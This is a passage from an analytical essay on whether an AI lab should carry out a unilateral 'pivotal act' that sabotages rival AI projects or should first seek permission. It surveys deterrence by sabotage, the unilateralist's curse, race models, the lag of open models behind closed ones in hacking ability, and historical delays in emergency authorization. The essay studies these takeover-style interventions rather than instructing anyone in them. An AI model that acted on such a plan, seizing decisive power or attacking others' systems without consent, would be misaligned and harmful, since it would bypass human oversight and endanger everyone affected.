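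A defender of pivotal acts could answer that incompetent governments may not notice the laboratory until it is too late. That may be true, but governments alert enough to stop the laboratory might also be alert enough to regulate AI once someone shows them that any leading developer could soon threaten the state.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a policy on this fear in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called the policy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, if a state tries to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

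The rivals have a reason to attack whether the project fails or succeeds, because a leading state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and one that keeps control can impose its will on the others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as bribing or blackmailing insiders to tamper with training data. After that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

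They think the target could do little to protect itself. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction. They therefore expect that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would most likely end in extreme escalation with China. A company that tried a pivotal act might provoke the same response against its host country, since officials in Beijing would have little reason to believe Washington knew nothing about it.

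All this assumes that rivals detect the bid in time. Hendrycks and colleagues have fair grounds for assuming so when the project is large. Big data centres are visible in satellite images. A large share of the top researchers on an American project would be Chinese nationals. At most AI companies, a spy could get in through a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. The paper also proposes inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is building a dangerous model, so that states needn't rely on espionage alone.

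But the same paper warns that progress may speed up sharply once AI systems do AI research without human help. At a modest tenfold speedup, a decade of development would take a year. An intelligence agency whose information was six months old would then have missed as much progress as now takes five years.

The main criticism of the scheme, which the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues assume. Governments can count chips and data centres more easily than they can measure what a project has achieved, and a better algorithm can make a project far more capable without more chips. So a government might miss a real bid or attack an ordinary project by mistake.

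The laboratory planning its week of sabotage would be especially hard to catch. It could run the attack from a data centre that already serves customers, so satellite images would show nothing new. Its rivals would have to learn of the plan from a spy or a former employee. Deterrence would not stop an attack they failed to discover, and they might also mistake a rumour for a real plan and act on it.

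Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage of its AI project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. The most frightened rival therefore decides for everyone, which is a case of the unilateralist's curse. The saboteur, like the enforcers in MIRI's "Threat of Sabotage" regime, would have only its own government's approval. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will accept inspections to avoid being attacked, and that the standoff won't last for decades.

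### Gathering power and asking for it

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made a broader claim about people who did not intend to attack anyone. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise large sums, seek influence inside governments and companies, favour like-minded people for jobs and grants, and try to keep research and model weights from being released. Ngo thought that everyone who gets things done does some of this, but that AI safety advocates do more of it than most advocacy groups because they feel unusual urgency, judge actions by their consequences, and focus on elites.

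He argued that people defend themselves against anyone who seems to be gathering power, and usually ignore the reasons given. This is sensible because so many people invent good reasons for wanting power. His examples of resistance include public criticism of withholding models and of billionaire funding, journalism that treats AI safety as a kind of conspiracy, and a movement that promotes open-source AI and faster progress.

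These are fairly mild reactions to behaviour that was itself fairly mild. They suggest that a forcible shutdown would provoke something much worse, but they aren't evidence of how much worse, or of whether it would cause a catastrophe. Ngo thought people often overrate the importance of bad publicity and sacrifice too much to avoid it. He was more worried that people who feel they must *ensure* that AI goes well start trying to control anyone who might spoil the plan. When this backfires, they become more worried and try to take more control. A pivotal act is the extreme case of this mindset, because the plan succeeds without anyone else's cooperation.

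Ngo recommended work that outsiders are less likely to see as a grab for power, such as informing the public and building safeguards against concentrated power. One reader replied that safety advocates should also get better at winning power struggles, even if this was uncooperative. A later reviewer accepted Ngo's facts but thought the post had little value, because Ngo had underestimated how quickly American politics would polarize any issue that voters noticed. On this view, advocates who take their case to the public may turn half of it against them. That is a problem for anybody seeking a broad mandate, but gathering power quietly wouldn't necessarily go better, because the public may find out.

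The most demanding current call for a mandate is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

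The statement would require permission to build a powerful system, while a rule about pivotal acts would require permission to use one against others. A laboratory that obeyed the statement would never have to choose whether to attack its rivals, unless a system short of superintelligence gave it the power to do so. But the statement doesn't say how anyone would measure public buy-in, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of people in India. It also doesn't say who would stop a developer that ignored the ban, and Yudkowsky's argument is about such a developer.

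### Critch's alternative

Critch proposes a pivotal process instead of a pivotal act, and suggests that one might produce an "AI immune system". People would make the whole internet far more secure, including satellites and household devices. They would also install a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

If one company imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. In Critch's version, several states and companies each do a part. One might design the pulse emitters, another build them, and others install them in their own territory. He assumes for the sake of argument that the finished system would be enough, because he is interested in how people would put it in place.

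Critch thinks this route is safer because the world changes piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier in some ways, since nobody has to assemble a team willing to attack everyone else, and nobody alarms others by trying to change the whole world alone. AI companies can help by showing surprising new abilities to influential, neutral outsiders well before AGI, so that those outsiders begin to support regulation. He does not predict that any of this will succeed.

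Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wondered whether Critch's plan included a global dictatorship and drones to kill political leaders who resisted. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are.

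Other readers found practical problems. A system that detects rogue AI would have to process a lot of information in complicated ways, so a clever AI could probably hack it. The system would also make mistakes. One engineer thought the emitters would amount to missiles, and asked what would happen if a system in the United States located a rogue AI in China.

Yudkowsky was right that Critch's finished system involves a lot of force, but Critch's claim was about how the system gets built. A process that starts with consent can at least stop when people withhold it. Suppose forty countries install the emitters and Brazil refuses. The forty can leave a gap in the system, where a rogue AI might run, or they can coerce Brazil. Coercion would still be force without consent, though with the backing of forty governments instead of one company's board.

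Yudkowsky's institute has since written a much less vague proposal, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It allows sabotage and military strikes against countries that refuse, the case he had asked about. So a detailed pivotal process can also be frightening. It may still cause less fear than a secret plan, because governments can read the rules, bargain over them, and learn how to avoid an attack.

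### The gain-of-function comparison

One reader told Critch that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reader thought that people who favour pivotal acts mostly know a joint effort would be better, but don't believe anyone can persuade the United Nations to care. Their favourite evidence was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other agent so that it spreads more easily, infects new species or causes worse disease. The scientists want to predict how viruses might evolve and to prepare vaccines, but an altered virus could escape.

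In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalled telling people in early 2021 to treat biological risk as a practice run for AI. The case for banning gain-of-function research was about as easy to make as such cases get. A pandemic had just killed millions, the public often paid for the laboratories, and by his account only about half a dozen researchers thought the work was cool and might be helpful. Yet Soares wrote that reformers had achieved approximately nothing, despite "valiant effort". AI is a harder case, because it has enormous commercial interests behind it and the argument that it will cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Wentworth made the same point when he asked Critch how exactly a demonstration of AI's abilities would lead governments to ban dangerous AI jointly, when they hadn't banned gain-of-function research.

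Some readers thought Soares was generalizing too much from one example. Governments had acted on the Y2K computer bug, on asteroid tracking, and on securing Soviet weapons after the Cold War. A government can also fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. One reader who had worked on British policy during the pandemic concluded that influencing policy was easy. Another said that campaigners normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years, with many failures along the way. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than anything governments have managed before, so past successes give only limited reason for optimism.

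Part of the comparison is now out of date. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. An executive order had already suspended federal funding of work that might qualify. Under the new policy, an independent board reviews borderline proposals, and researchers who discover that their work qualifies as dangerous must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. Agencies were due to implement the policy in mid-November, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

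One government has now acted, more than six years after the pandemic began, but its policy is still far from the global ban that Soares had in mind. It encourages other countries to stop the research but cannot make them. According to a footnote, stopping all such work by American organizations would take further legislation. Laboratories without federal money are only strongly encouraged to follow similar procedures, though they could lose future funding if they don't.

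That last limit matters most for AI. The federal government could act without Congress because it was funding the research, but private investors fund the leading AI systems, so a similar funding rule would barely affect them. The policy also drew an objection that AI regulators would face. CIDRAP reports that the American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Even where the danger is fairly well understood, experts disagree about whether stopping the research makes people safer.

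Some people had hoped that campaigning for this ban would prepare them for a campaign on AI. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a comment on Critch's first essay, suggested that campaigners would learn what works, or at least what doesn't, without making the AI industry hostile or tying AI safety to one political party. The American policy gives them a partial success to learn from, but little reason to expect a mandate within the few months that a leading AI company might have.

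### Harm on one side of the scale

The same comment separated two questions that people in the discussion kept treating as one: whether regulating AI is close to impossible, and whether planning a pivotal act would make enemies and spread fear. The commenter believed to some degree that both were true, and had not seen anyone weigh them against each other.

Critch wrote that the side effects of intending a pivotal act "might outweigh the benefit". He described those side effects carefully but never estimated the benefit. Wentworth, who put the benefit at multiple orders of magnitude, told Critch that his case was incomplete. To justify aiming for a joint solution, someone has to argue either that a unilateral act would be so bad that avoiding it justifies a much higher chance of extinction, or that aiming for a unilateral act would not reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming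 for a joint solution would. Wentworth supposed that most critics of pivotal acts believed the second, but Critch had not argued for it.

Christiano came closer to a comparison when he judged that ordinary policy was more likely to succeed than humanity was to survive, going by Yudkowsky's estimates of survival. But those estimates are so low that even a policy with a poor chance of success could exceed them. The deterrence argument shows that a bid for dominance could start a war between nuclear powers, and Ngo's examples show that people resist those who gather power. Neither includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe would be if the careful developer waited and a careless one caught up.

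## What formal models say

Decades before anyone argued about pivotal acts, economists compared the harm of acting without consent with the harm of waiting for it. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group may act. Their answer, in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, depends on both harms, because requiring more members to agree reduces the first but increases the second.

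The external cost is what a member expects to suffer from other people's decisions. If any one member can act in the group's name, everyone has to put up with many decisions they would have opposed. This cost falls as more people have to agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity because each member can block whatever would hurt them. The decision cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, and it rises as more people have to agree. It rises slowly at first, since the others can go around a member who asks for too much. Near unanimity they need everyone, so each member can hold out for most of the gains. Buchanan and Tullock thought the decision cost might approach infinity in a large group, counting the good bargains that are never made. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

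Both costs can be treated as probabilities of catastrophe. The external cost is the chance that a stabilizing intervention goes ahead and causes a catastrophe, perhaps because the people intervening lose control of the AI or because the attack starts a war. The decision cost is the chance that somebody else causes a catastrophe while the talks continue or after they fail.

Buchanan and Tullock thought people would insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could do them severe damage. In their example, a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a plot may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. Leaving the plot alone does no severe damage. With AI, both acting and doing nothing may lead to severe damage, so the size of the possible harm doesn't show that nearly everyone should have to agree.

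They also distinguished a rule that lets any person act from one that names a single person to decide. If any taxpayer can order road repairs at public expense, the town will repair too many roads, since each taxpayer gets the benefit and pays only a small share of the bill. A single road commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less. They wrote in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only the cost of deciding counts. Five laboratories that can each attack when they like are like the taxpayers, while a president who alone can approve an attack is more like the commissioner. Requiring the president's approval is quicker than negotiating a treaty and safer than letting each laboratory decide, but it may not reassure other countries.

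The theory fits states less well than it fits townspeople. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that people choose the rule before they know which side of later decisions they will be on, but the United States and China have a fair idea of who is ahead in AI. Buchanan and Tullock also wrote that a dominant group with purely economic motives would never choose rules that gave the others an equal say. So the leading country may reject the rule with the lowest total risk.

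### The unilateralist's curse

The town repairs too many roads because its taxpayers are selfish, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that letting any one party act alone is dangerous even when everyone wants the common good. In one of the paper's examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphates into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth disagrees and cools the planet anyway.

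Suppose each of N actors independently has a chance p of wrongly favouring a harmful act. If each can act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five actors and a 10% error rate, that is 41%. If the five decide by majority vote instead, at least three have to make the mistake, and the chance of the harmful act falls below 1%.

Requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem. If five actors must all agree to a good act, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, they fail to act 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. They cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

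| Approvals needed, out of five | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act fails to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | Almost never |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | Almost never | 41% |

A majority vote is best here if good and harmful proposals are equally common and missing a good act is as bad as carrying out a harmful one. If carrying out a harmful act is ten times as bad as missing a good one, requiring four approvals is slightly better. The table leaves out the months it takes to collect the approvals.

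A single decider with the same error rate gets it wrong 10% of the time in either direction. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, since tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. But they warn that leaving the decision to national law creates a new curse among nations, because the most enthusiastic nation will probably allow the act. If five presidents can each approve an attack, and each has a 10% chance of approving one wrongly, the risk that at least one does so is back at 41%.

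They also doubt that only those able to act should vote, because some people could have built the means to act but chose not to, thinking it was a bad idea. For example, a vote among laboratories that have already built sabotage systems would leave out the laboratories that decided against building them.

The LessWrong post *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains how an actor who knows about the curse can allow for it. An actor's choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others presumably all think the act is harmful. If five actors are each right 75% of the time and only one favours the act, the chance that it is good is less than 4%, so that actor should hold back. But if everyone reasons this way, they all hold back whatever they think. The actor then can't infer the others' opinions from their restraint, and should go by its own opinion after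 all.

One solution is for each actor who favours an act to carry it out only some of the time. With fifteen actors, the best frequency is about 15%. A harmful act then still goes ahead about 43% of the time, compared with almost 99% if everyone follows their first impression. A majority vote gets it wrong less than 2% of the time, so consulting the others works much better than careful reasoning by each actor alone.

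AI laboratories would also face the decision at different times. The first one able to attack learns nothing from the others' inaction, because they can't attack yet. If it holds back, another faces the same choice a few months later, and the chance that one of them eventually attacks keeps growing.

Armstrong (2016) argued in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society already has defences against such mistakes in many fields. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the danger. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI involved all three. If an AI wrongly chose to carry out a week of sabotage, no later testing would catch the mistake.

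Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their advice might have done harm in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong to leak them. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend unilateral action. But Bostrom and colleagues also say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action.

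### A calculation with assumed numbers

None of this includes the danger that builds up while people deliberate. Suppose a laboratory could act now but asks for permission, and the answer takes T months. Each month there is a chance h that somebody else causes a catastrophe. The laboratory gets permission with probability g. The chance of catastrophe is a if it acts with permission, and q if it hears no and obeys. Then:

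risk of waiting = 1 − (1 − h)^T + (1 − h)^T × [g·a + (1 − g)·q]

The first term is the chance that somebody else causes a catastrophe during the wait. The second is the chance that the world gets through the wait but suffers a catastrophe afterward.

Suppose h is 1%, T is twelve months, g is 80%, a is 5% and q is 40%. The risk from the wait itself is then 11%, and the total risk of waiting is 22%. If we also assume that acting at once carries a 20% risk, acting at once looks slightly better.

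But a laboratory that is ready to act at once has probably prepared for some time. Suppose its rivals suspected this for 24 months, and their reaction added a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each month. This anticipation effect raises the risk of the policy of acting at once to 29%, so waiting is better. The comparison leaves out the ordinary danger in those 24 months because it is the same under both policies. If the danger from others is instead 2% a month, waiting carries a 31% risk, and acting at once is better again.

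| Policy | Others' danger 1% a month | Others' danger 2% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Wait twelve months for an answer | 22% | 31% |
| Act at once, with no anticipation effect | 20% | 20% |
| Act at once, after 24 months of anticipation effect | 29% | 29% |

When others pose a 1% danger each month, an anticipation effect of just over 0.1% a month is enough to make waiting for authorization the better choice. Without that effect, waiting is better only if the answer comes within about nine months or the chance of approval is above about 86%.

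The case for waiting also depends heavily on how much permission reduces the risk of acting. The calculation puts the risk at 5% for authorized action and 20% for unauthorized action. It assumes that outsiders would find faults in the plan and that permission would prevent most of the backlash. Someone who thinks outsiders would find no faults and nobody would fight back anyway should put both risks at 20%. Waiting then carries a 33% risk even when the danger from others is only 1% a month, and acting at once is better with or without the anticipation effect. So people who agree about how fast rivals are moving can still disagree about waiting if they disagree about how much an outside check would improve the action.

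The formula assumes that the danger from others is the same every month, but a laboratory with a six-month lead might face almost none until its rivals catch up. If the danger is zero for six months and 2% a month after that, a twelve-month wait still brings the total risk to about 22%. A wait of less than six months adds no risk, so the total stays at 12%. Delay is therefore dangerous mainly when it outlasts the lead, and how often that would happen is an empirical question.

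Prior authorization could shorten the delay. If officials only have to confirm that the agreed conditions hold, and this takes a month, the risk is 13% or 14%, depending on the danger from others. Rivals might also fear an authorized plan. If they reacted as badly as they would to an unauthorized one, and the danger from others was 1% a month, the total risk would be about 23%, compared with 29% for acting at once without permission. This assumes that somebody has agreed to the arrangement in advance.

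### How enmity makes a race less safe

The calculation assumed an anticipation effect without explaining how one might arise. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) offers one way to model it. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and each team chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

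A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

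With five teams, the chance of disaster is 20% when enmity is 0.5 and 60% when it is at its maximum of 1. With three teams, it is 33% at full enmity. These figures assume µ = 2, which means that the gap between the most and least capable possible teams is twice what any team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

A team that expects a rival to wreck its computers has reason to fear that rival's success, so a plan for a pivotal act plausibly raises enmity, much as Critch predicts. A successful pivotal act would also reduce the number of teams to one, which is its appeal. Because teams in this model can't attack each other, the model doesn't show which effect is larger. But enmity would rise when rivals learned of the plan, while the number of teams would fall only if the plan worked.

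Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With five teams, µ = 2 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 20% if no team knows any team's capability, 44% if each knows only its own, and 45% if every team knows everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut its precautions. Asking for permission could raise the risk in this way, since a laboratory has to reveal what it has built.

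### Later race models

Economists have since changed several of these assumptions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

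*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two states deciding when to deploy AGI, where a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whichever one caused it. The model assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys an equally risky system. The expected harm from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether a state goes first or second, and it cancels out when the state compares the two options. Even making the catastrophe ten times worse gives neither state a reason to wait. The harm no longer cancels out if a state that deploys an unsafe system faces its own penalty, or if one state thinks its system is safer than the other's.

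In the same paper, benevolent preemption adds a "saviour premium" to the incentive to go first. It equals D × (π_self − π_rival), where D is the harm from a catastrophe and each π is the chance that a developer's system is safe. Suppose a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning is good, and a developer thinks its own system is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's. The saviour premium then equals the value of winning. If both developers believe this about their own systems, at least one is wrong, but each still has a stronger incentive to go first the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be.

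Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a more hopeful result by letting two firms slow down, speed up and watch each other. The danger depends on how far the leading system is ahead of safety research, so a pause reduces it by letting the research catch up. Let α be the rate at which a firm's progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full-speed development. If the danger from racing per unit of time is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer stable, because one firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept going. Between the two values, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

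That middle range has width (1 − g)β, so it widens as each firm has more to lose from its rival's progress. Within it, each firm will slow down if it expects its rival to do so and race if it expects a race. A suspected plan for a pivotal act could do great harm in this range by changing what the other firms expect.

Information also has a different effect in this model. Restraint is harder to sustain in the middle range if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because one firm can secretly build a lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose its safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh let each firm respond to what it sees. Showing outsiders a new system may therefore provoke a race if they can only react by cutting precautions, but may help prevent one if they can reward restraint.

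In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same economists model two firms that each suspect the other will never stop. If trust is low, every stable outcome ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, both firms might stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection can hurt at first, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. A developer that seems to be preparing to overpower everyone looks a lot like a rival that will never stop.

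Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a case that supports the fear of waiting. In their model, two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. If losing control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If the states are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe, both race. But sometimes the leader prefers to pause while the state behind sees a small chance to overtake it and races. A leader that waits for permission then gives a less careful rival time to catch up. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so they would not have been looking for this result.

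### Errors the formulas leave out

The 41% figure for the curse holds only if the actors err independently. AI laboratories read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose all five rely on one safety test, which misleads them 10% of the time. The chance that at least one wrongly acts is then 10% instead of 41%, which removes the curse. But a majority vote also goes wrong 10% of the time, because all five votes depend on the same test. A second opinion is useful only if it comes from someone who has different evidence or judges it differently.

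Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everybody wants the common good. But a developer that wants to rule the world can give the same reasons for acting as a well-meaning one. The people who grant permission may also have their own motives. A government might refuse so that its own laboratory can catch up, which would lower the chance of permission in the calculation and perhaps raise the risk after a refusal. The totals also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. If a permanent dictatorship counts, the risk of acting, with or without permission, has to include the chance of one.

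Most of the models also leave out a developer's bias about its own reliability, although the saviour premium illustrates the possible effects. Suppose shared optimism raises each laboratory's chance of wrongly favouring a harmful attack from 10% to 30%. With five laboratories deciding separately, the chance that at least one attacks rises to 83%, while a majority vote among them would wrongly favour the attack 16% of the time. Adding equally optimistic laboratories to the vote would reduce that error slowly, and adding outsiders with no stake in the system would help more.

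Even a small bias could change the decision. In the calculation without an anticipation effect, the laboratory compared a 20% risk from acting at once with a 22% risk from waiting. If the true risk of acting was 23%, it should have waited. Estimating the risk of using an untried AI system against an entire industry to within three percentage points would probably be very difficult.

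## Whether permission can come in time

Permission would come too late if getting it took longer than the leading developer's lead lasted. Researchers now publish rough measurements of such leads every few months. Nobody seems to keep similar statistics on how long permission takes, so the best substitute is to count how many days it took in some past emergencies.

### How far behind the followers are

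The usual measurement compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

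The figure changes daily. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since because nobody has released a better open model. When somebody does, a laboratory counting on a three-month lead could lose a month of it in a single day.

For a laboratory that wants to break into its rivals' computers, the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability matters more than the gap in general ability, and it seems to be longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

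A few months earlier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave a wider range of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The long attack is more like a week of sabotage than the short tasks are, but AISI has run fewer tests of that kind, and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

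Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so at any one time they could complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. The faster both groups improve, the less time a lead of that size lasts. If AI research sped up tenfold for leaders and followers alike, the 1.74-fold advantage would last only 13 days, while legislatures would act no faster than before.

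### Why a gap in scores is only a proxy

The lead time that matters runs from when the first developer could carry out a stabilizing intervention to when somebody else could cause a catastrophe, and benchmark scores don't show when either point arrives.

The closest rival is usually another closed company. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability from two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Against such a rival, a lead might last weeks. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score with unreleased models before any public model did, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the public one, depending on which company is holding back more.

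Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, but not if the leader keeps that model secret. A secret system might therefore stay ahead for longer than past gaps suggest. A sudden jump could also prolong a lead, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

Most importantly, an AI model can be dangerous while still behind the leading models. When a software maker publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. In an October 2026 report in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of the Firefox browser. It produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each while six to seven months behind the leaders. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that open models were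 already too advanced for anyone to restrict such abilities to well-meaning users.

Browser attacks fall far short of a global catastrophe. But causing a catastrophe may take less ability than preventing everyone else from causing one. In that case, the acute risk period would begin before any developer could end it, and the laboratory would have no useful lead. Otherwise, the measurements suggest a lead of a few weeks to a little over half a year.

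### Four emergencies

Rwanda is the best-known case of permission that came too late. Extremists began killing Tutsi across the country on 7 April 1994, when about 2,500 UN peacekeepers were already there. Two weeks later the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. On 17 May, 40 days into the genocide, it authorized 5,500 troops to protect civilians, but by 25 July only about 550 were in place. By then the extremists had lost the war, and at least half a million people were dead.

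Until France offered its own troops in a letter of 20 June, no powerful government had wanted to go, and this was a bigger obstacle than the Council's procedures. The Council approved the French mission two days later. The number of lives that earlier action would have saved is also uncertain. The political scientist Alan Kuperman later estimated that a large American force, sent as soon as Washington could have recognized the genocide, would have saved about 125,000 people, a quarter of the Tutsi victims by his count. Others think a modest force could have stopped most of the killing.

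An authorization rule held up Covid testing in the United States. On 4 February 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Under the emergency rules, other laboratories then needed the FDA's authorization to use their own tests. The government's kits were faulty, and most state laboratories couldn't use them. Twenty-five days later, on 29 February, the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their methods. The virus had meanwhile spread largely undetected. Nobody knows how many infections an earlier change would have prevented.

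The FDA soon made the opposite mistake. On 16 March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without its authorization. Companies sold many inaccurate tests, and the FDA tightened the rules on 4 May.

The Security Council has also acted quickly. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after al-Qaeda attacked the United States, it unanimously passed Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. The resolution did not define terrorism and had no end date, and some governments used the resulting laws against their political opponents.

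The US bank rescue of 2008 took about as long to authorize. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy banks' bad mortgage assets, with a clause that would have stopped courts from reviewing its decisions. The House of Representatives rejected a revised bill on 29 September, and share prices fell about 7% that day. On 3 October Congress passed a much longer version with more oversight.

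Passing the 2008 bank rescue quickly still left Congress with less control over how the money was used. Within two weeks the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks, which was not what it had told Congress the money was for. In December the Senate blocked a rescue of car companies, and President George W. Bush lent them money from the bank fund anyway.

| Decision | Days from the crisis to permission | Days from an earlier warning or draft |
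|---|---|---|
| More UN troops for Rwanda | 40 | 126, from a UN commander's warning |
| Covid tests by other US laboratories | 25, from the first authorized test | 49, from publication of the virus's genome |
| Resolution 1373 | 17 | 659, from the adoption of a similar treaty |
| US bank rescue | 18 | 171, from a Treasury plan for such a crisis |

The second count is the fairer comparison because the laboratory would be asking officials to act on a danger that hasn't yet done any visible harm. On that count, three of the four decisions took longer than Kimi's 93 days. Counting from the crisis, even the slowest took less than half that time, which seems encouraging for people who want the laboratory to wait, but that count starts when people are already dying or banks are already failing.

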